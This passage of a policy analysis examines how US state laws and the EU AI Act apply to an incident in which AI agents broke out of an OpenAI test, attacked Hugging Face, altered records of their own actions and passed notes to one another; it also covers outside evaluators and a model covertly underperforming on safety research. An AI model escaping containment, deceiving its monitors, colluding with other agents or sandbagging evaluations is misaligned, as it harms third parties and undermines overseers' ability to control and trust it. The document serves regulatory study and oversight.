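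| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No actual harm, but a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got around barriers and altered some records of their own actions | Arguable |

The agents' conduct was close to what the Legislature feared. They carried out a cyberattack with little or no human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But most of SB 53's incident categories require physical injury or enormous losses, so the law leaves out near misses. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers added some of this restriction late, when they narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

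The provision on deception is the exception, and it is also the most relevant to AI systems that resist control. Whether it covers the intrusion depends on several points.

One question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. They broke through a flawed package service, which is an attack on a barrier but not obviously a deception. The altered records are better evidence of deception, although Wijk and colleagues saw signs only of an attempt to fool the automated scorer, not people. The attorney general could argue that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI could answer that a program for marking tests is not a safety control.

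SB 53 also excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The intrusion began in an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure how well agents could exploit weaknesses in programs it gave them, not whether they would deceive their developer. Read literally, the exclusion does not apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a broader exclusion, under which the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation.

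Finally, the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which SB 53 gives no way to measure. The intrusion could be read mainly as a failure of ordinary security that revealed a badly sealed test, or as a warning about control, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. The developer makes this judgement first, because it decides whether to file a report.

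A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion, though the weak evidence of deception makes that argument difficult. But at a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

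The critics Mission Local quotes object to the threshold, not to the state's reading of it. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident and says people who dismissed such risks as science fiction were wrong. He wrote that bill and was running for Congress at the time, so his view is not neutral. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes the more limited claim that the earlier bill would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits.

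### Enforcement so far

Although the incident fell below the reporting threshold, OpenAI could still have broken another part of SB 53. If its published framework promised precautions for internal use and staff did not take them, that would be a violation regardless of how much harm resulted. A materially misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could also be a violation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack and could reasonably examine both possibilities.

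Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her uncertainty suggests that the state is not yet doing much to verify compliance.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

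OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation as well as after release. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. But it defines an incident narrowly, counting a model's conduct if it could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

That wording would fit the attack on Hugging Face well. It refers to what the conduct *could* do, so a developer would not have to wait for an injury or a billion-dollar loss before acting. But the proposed definition focuses on outsiders, so it would not cover the incident if the agents had broken only into OpenAI's own research cluster, where they read credentials for its monitoring tool. A system that can interfere with its developer's monitoring is at least as worrying for human control.

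Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has already begun tightening security around its own tests, which the company said took "substantial engineering work". The amendment would require OpenAI's large competitors to do similar work. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support the change, though it does not make the change a bad one.

OpenAI made its request late in the legislative year. Newsom's deadline for signing that session's bills was 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California's remaining tasks included getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

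### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted versions of the same law. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Illinois's is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in early July 2026, days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a "core regulatory template".

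| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar, but exempts universities and requires a link to New York | Closely follows California and New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
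| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | Not in the Act | Yes |

New York's deadline runs from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also requires developers to register with the state. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* gives the Illinois deadlines. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the audits start a year later. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn.

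A shorter deadline could have made a difference in July. If the alert that OpenAI's staff traced on 27 June had been a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the compromise began. But a deadline matters only for an incident that meets the law's definition, and the other two states' definitions closely follow California's. Booth concluded that New York's threshold was also far too high to cover the intrusion. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often held up legislation.

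Illinois's main addition is a requirement for independent safety audits of frontier models, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the first such state mandate. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

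The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own standards. An auditor could have objected to OpenAI's unmonitored tests if the company's framework required monitoring. Otherwise, the company could have passed the audit without monitoring them.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the approach in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and values that it holds developers to their own safety commitments.

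The July intrusion gives this argument some support. A legislature in 2025 was very unlikely to write a rule against agents leaving one another notes in a service for installing software. A general duty to look for ways that models evade oversight, and to describe the precautions against them, can cover methods nobody has thought of yet. Detailed technical requirements might also have required companies to guard against outdated problems.

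The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's law to American securities regulation, under which a company must tell investors about its risks but the government does not decide whether its shares are a good buy. Disclosure offers less protection against AI systems, because investors can refuse to buy shares they consider too risky, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's agents by refusing to buy from OpenAI. Even a careful reader of OpenAI's public documents would not have known about an unreleased model in a private test.

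The more basic objection is that a company can report a severe risk accurately and on time, as SB 53 requires, and then carry on. The Office of Emergency Services can receive a report of a model evading its developer's control, but SB 53 does not authorise it to order the developer to suspend a test or shut the model down. Even if the law had required a report by 30 June, OpenAI could have filed it and kept the test running. An alarmed official might have telephoned the company, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the test.

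A defender of SB 53 can reply that companies do stop, and that the law makes it harder for them to break a promise to stop. Fortune reported that less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and said it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. If a developer's published framework commits it to such a pause, continuing the work would be a violation.

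However, the developer can rewrite the framework. OpenAI was revising its own safety rules after the attack, according to Constantin. SB 53 does not require the state to approve changes or forbid a developer to weaken a commitment, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

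## The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, several powers that California's law leaves out. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, examine a model, require the developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, take the model off the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such attacks.

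### Four short duties and a long code

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". These are risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could cause significant harm across the EU, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the rules by training more efficiently.

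Article 55 of the Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) puts four duties on the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

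The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in SB 53. A California developer complies if it publishes a plan and follows it, even if the plan is poor. In the EU, a company could follow its plan and still break the law because the plan left too much risk in place.

Article 55 does not define how much risk is acceptable or how many tests are enough. Independent experts drafted a more detailed guide, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. A signatory can show compliance more easily, but following the Code is not conclusive proof that it complies with the Act.

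### What the Code requires on loss of control

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of control. A company must therefore assess loss of control even if it considers the danger remote. The chapter lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes of loss of control. It also lists tendencies that companies should look for, including two that closely fit the July intrusion: "colluding" with other AI models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position.

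Suppose a signatory is training a model to work on software for days at a time. It first writes a safety framework explaining how it will judge and reduce risks. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The framework also sets when the company will run quick tests during training, for example each time the computation used doubles.

Before release, the company carries out a full assessment. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as an agent finding an administrator's password and switching off monitoring. It tests whether the model could do this and whether it tends to, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers by deliberately performing badly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and usually requires outside evaluators.

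The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself. For loss of control, these criteria must include measurable levels of capability, with at least one level that the model has not reached. For example, one level might be the ability to hide a forbidden action from a human reviewer, and a higher level the ability to also hide it from automated monitors. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or the model gets around a safeguard.

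If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. This limit can apply long before release, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

The chapter's security rules count AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Signatories must keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's parameters and run models in isolated environments. Such a register might have helped OpenAI find every version of its internal model sooner.

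But these security measures mainly protect the model from theft, and the isolation is meant to stop a model from copying itself out. In July the agents attacked someone else without moving their own parameters. The Code covers that danger under safety mitigations. It gives examples, such as filtering a model's outputs and monitoring groups of agents, but leaves the choice of mitigations to the company.

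The company must normally give the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of the model's behaviour directly as well as read the company's description of it. The company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

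### Reporting deadlines

The Code sets deadlines for reporting an incident with one of these models, based on what the model directly or indirectly caused. The Act does not specify a number of days.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's parameters | 5 days |
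| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed.

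For the July intrusion, the reporting period probably began between 19 July, when OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials, and 21 July, when the company announced the connection. The first report would then have been due between 24 and 26 July. The attack had ended on 13 July, so the report would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, though it could have helped officials investigate.

An earlier event might have required a report. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI's security staff found that someone had taken over the service its agents installed software from. If that was a serious breach and the staff suspected their own agents, a report was due between 10 and 12 July. Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in Brussels, who would have had no particular reason to warn Hugging Face.

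Unlike SB 53, the Code also addresses near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss. But if the near miss undermines the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, the company has to revise its model report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. A company that decided a model's escape from a test was not a serious incident could therefore still have to explain to the AI Office why that argument holds.

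### The AI Office's powers and staff

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for using its new powers. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, one day before OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack.

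The Commission can begin by asking for documents and information. To test a model itself, it can demand access to the source code, the model's parameters and the machines that host it, up to the level that the company's own employees have. Officials may inspect and change the running system's state. They can also make the company switch off logging of their activity, so that it cannot learn which tests the regulator considers important.

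If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, including a ban on putting a model on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require evidence that on its face shows both a breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, so the Commission cannot order them for an alarming model whose developer has broken no rule.

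The fines are also much larger than California's. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, refusing access to a model, ignoring a required measure or supplying misleading information. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

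Few people are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, gave a slightly higher figure. She told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 people, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

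The team is small by either count, given how much evidence it may have to examine. Anthropic missed one of its own incidents when it first searched its records. A European official with full access to a developer's records would have the same difficulty finding incidents, without the developer's knowledge of its own systems.

The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate models, after checking any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. The Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators who examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI, as a member of the panel. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more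 capable ones with little human input.

### The first requests

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

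The Commission then hardened its public tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order", and pointed out that the Commission can recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said that the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies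 run models in environments they cannot break out of, the safeguard that failed in July.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

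The Commission was still gathering information on 24 November, the date of Uuk's newsletter. That is slow for a company waiting to learn whether its systems are at risk, but the Commission's questions go well beyond what California can ask. No provision of SB 53 would let a state official ask OpenAI how many similar incidents it had experienced and fine it for a misleading answer.

### Was the July intrusion a serious incident?

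The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm (DLA Piper, 2025). One of these is death or serious harm to a person's health, and there are no reports that the attack on Hugging Face caused either.

The official would then look for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure in the way a power grid is. In any case, the company removed the intruder within days, so the disruption was not irreversible.

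A breach of duties that protect fundamental rights is more plausible. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents collected credentials and used accounts on other services. If some of these belonged to identifiable people in the EU, somebody may have broken data protection law. The official would have to establish whose data it was, what the agents did with it and which company failed in its duty. This may be one reason the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU.

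The best argument is probably serious harm to property. Agents took over servers and copied private code, and Hugging Face then had to investigate, replace credentials and secure its systems. OpenAI could answer that copying code does not damage it and that Hugging Face still has its servers. The Act does not specify how serious the harm must be. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague and that industry has criticised this. Here the vagueness helps the regulator, because the EU's definition has no minimum figure for damage, while California's equivalent requires more than $1 billion.

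The Code lists cyberattacks by name and gives companies five days to report them, but it also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own wording. A cyberattack that causes none of the harms listed in the Act therefore has a reporting deadline but may not count as a serious incident. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

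OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. Herbosch (2026), a legal scholar on the Commission's scientific panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, written with Hannes Bastians in October, that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

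OpenAI's filing does not show who is right, because a company under public scrutiny has good reasons to report even when it doubts that it must. Reporting also carries little legal risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that, under the Commission's template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch's conclusion about July is more convincing, because the incident harmed Hugging Face's property and the Code expressly mentions cyberattacks. His warning about future cases also fits the facts, because two circumstances that helped make this incident reportable could easily have been different.

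The agents attacked an outside company. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's research cluster, it would have been much harder to identify serious harm to anyone's property or rights. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If all of them had run on the internal research model, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply at all.

### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

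That argument starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, OpenAI's internal research prototype is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so nobody has to evaluate it or report what it does. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives the same reading and says a separate provision also puts such research outside the Act's scope. Lawyers whom Constantin cites also believe the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

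Lawyers who favour a wider reading can point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Code likewise refers to development before a model reaches the market and requires a company to approve its safety framework at least two weeks before release. These duties would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until its release.

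The wider reading is convincing for a model that the company eventually sells. Once GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, OpenAI was responsible for the risks of developing and using it, including during later tests. The reading is less convincing for a prototype that never goes on sale, because Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition. The Code is voluntary and only explains the Act, so it cannot extend Article 55 to such prototypes.

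The Act may also cover a model that its developer uses only internally, depending on what "placed on the market" means. The Act's recitals (introductory notes) treat a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. They make an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. If a developer never sells its best model but uses it every day to write the software behind its commercial products, the Commission could argue that the developer has placed the model on the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* supports this argument because it counts use in internal processes that are essential for a product or service offered to others as placing a model on the market.

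It is less clear that this covers the July test. OpenAI was measuring what the internal model could do, which looks more like research than like putting a system into service. That might change if OpenAI had also used the model for ordinary internal work. The Commission might also argue that the internal model was a version of one already on sale, since the Code treats variants with different training, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. To decide that, officials would need to know how OpenAI built the two models, which the company has not fully disclosed.

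The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, but a company might release a model in the United States months before offering it in Europe. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU.

Anthropic's incidents show how arbitrary the boundary can be. In one test Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and in another an unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts. Those affected had the same interest in protection in both cases, but the literal reading could cover the first model and exclude the second. California avoids part of this problem because SB 53 applies from the start of training and expressly requires reports on the risks of internal use. The EU has far stronger powers, but it is less clear that it may use them on an internal model.

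*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the intrusion shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. The simplest improvement for the EU would be to state that the research exemption ends when a model acts on systems outside the developer's control. Ordinary laboratory work would stay exempt, and developers would lose the incentive to keep describing a dangerous model as a prototype.

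### Binding duties with flexible content

Supporters of the EU's design can fairly claim that it will stay current longer than a list of technical rules would, because the duty to use up-to-date methods becomes more demanding as methods improve, without a new vote in Parliament. A signatory that learned about agents passing messages to one another in July would now struggle to defend a risk assessment that ignored the possibility. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations worldwide.

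The same flexibility makes a breach hard to prove. Two companies could test similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk of losing control was acceptable, and both could have followed the Code. To show that one of them was wrong, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is tolerable and enough evidence to defend that view in court. The Office could more easily fine a company for refusing to hand over a document.

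In November a group of civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders. As Uuk summarises it, the letter objects that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. It also wants the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. (The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes the newsletter.)

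The July case shows why a check on the company's own assessment matters. OpenAI had considered the risk but misjudged how well it could contain its models. An honest account of its precautions written in June would probably have described the test environment as isolated. An official with employee-level access might have noticed that it was connected to a shared service, but only if the unit, which has a few dozen people, had assigned someone to look.

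If the Commission fines a company, the dispute over internal models is likely to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Until the court rules, developers can't be sure whether the Act covers their unreleased models. Some company lawyers believe the Commission has no right to ask about these models, so it has to persuade companies to answer.

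## Outside checks on what developers disclose

Lawyers disagree about whether regulators may ask about internal models, and most of what the public learns about those models comes from the developers and the private evaluators they invite in. These evaluators start at a disadvantage because the developer decides what evidence to collect and AI models produce part of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, which covers Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that when Anthropic widened its search for incidents in which its models had attacked real systems, it used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

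### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. It considers its models unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and it thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it has, it relies on monitoring and restrictions to prevent a catastrophe, but it considers them only "somewhat likely" to succeed against hidden, pervasive misalignment.

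The claim about missed misalignment is the hardest to support. Anthropic bases it on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, on how it trained the current models, and on an assessment of their behaviour. These are all indirect reasons to expect no serious fault, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

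In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section's argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. They called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included passages the public did not see, so they had to take the company's description of its tests and safeguards largely on trust. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

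The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Those two judgements are compatible. A reviewer can conclude that the current risk is low because models have limited capabilities, while doubting the safeguards. But that conclusion holds only while the capabilities stay limited, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that they might change suddenly as models grow. Its most capable model on the date the report covers was one it used only internally, which it judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Good safeguards and reliable alignment training would still offer protection as models improve,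 but METR found those parts of the case less persuasive.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have followed the whole argument and still formed too favourable a view, even if everything in it was true. SB 53 does not require anyone to routinely compare redacted documents with the originals.

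In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that claim.

For the August report, METR examined the same subject with much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator could do more with that finding than with a general verdict of "low", because companies attach precautions to thresholds.

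### Why test results may mislead

Even an evaluator with full access has to consider that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's July exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI and Anthropic investigated afterwards. Both organisations had detailed access to the evidence, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason for the improvement. Better training could explain it, but so could greater awareness of being evaluated. Customers could expect better conduct outside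 the laboratory only if the cause were better training.

Test scores can also understate what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An evaluator who saw only the second figure would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so a test method that gives sound results on one model may fail on a later one.

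This finding weakens the kind of reasoning METR relied on. If the main reason for calling a risk low is that the models are not capable enough, the capability measurements have to be right. The finding concerns a different company's model and does not show that Anthropic's models hid anything in July, but Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be better at covert action, and more aware of evaluations, than it believes.

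It is also hard to tell from the scores companies publish whether training has made a model better aligned or has just taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators who examined OpenAI's records after the July intrusion, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have responded to some of these difficulties by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as an employee. They can watch a model during training, see how the company decides to use it, and question the staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators who see only the finished model and a finished report cannot do these things.

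On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. The company wants outsiders to examine the material and publish their evidence and reasoning. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

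OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | The developer's say over publication |
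|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review of Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR's research-automation review of Anthropic, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information |
| METR's team embedded at Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | No veto; may require narrow redactions |
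| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More control than over METR's reports |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | May redact confidential information and request delays |

The terms on scope and delay could matter as much as the absence of a veto. If an assessor's agreement covers a model's behaviour in finished tests, and an engineer tells the assessor that the company has switched off a monitor during training, the assessor may have no right to pursue the matter. Even if the matter falls within scope, a delay of several weeks could leave another company exposed. In July, agents reached Hugging Face's servers four days after OpenAI restarted its tests.

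Redactions do less damage when readers know about them. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers who learn that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence can give it less weight or ask a regulator to examine the evidence.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, about a month before it announced its agreements with assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals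 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

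OpenAI's position is reasonable in principle. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs rules about who may share what, and an agreement with an evaluator does not exempt every employee from those rules. An outsider would need to see the messages and the investigation's findings to judge whether the company applied such rules fairly. But even a justified dismissal could make colleagues more cautious if they don't know what they are allowed to share. An evaluator would struggle to notice this, because a worried employee can answer the questions asked and volunteer nothing more.

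SB 53's whistleblower protection does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. OpenAI admitted METR in November, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted to shut the organisation out, but it is still unclear which conversations an employee may have without permission.

### California's plan for auditors

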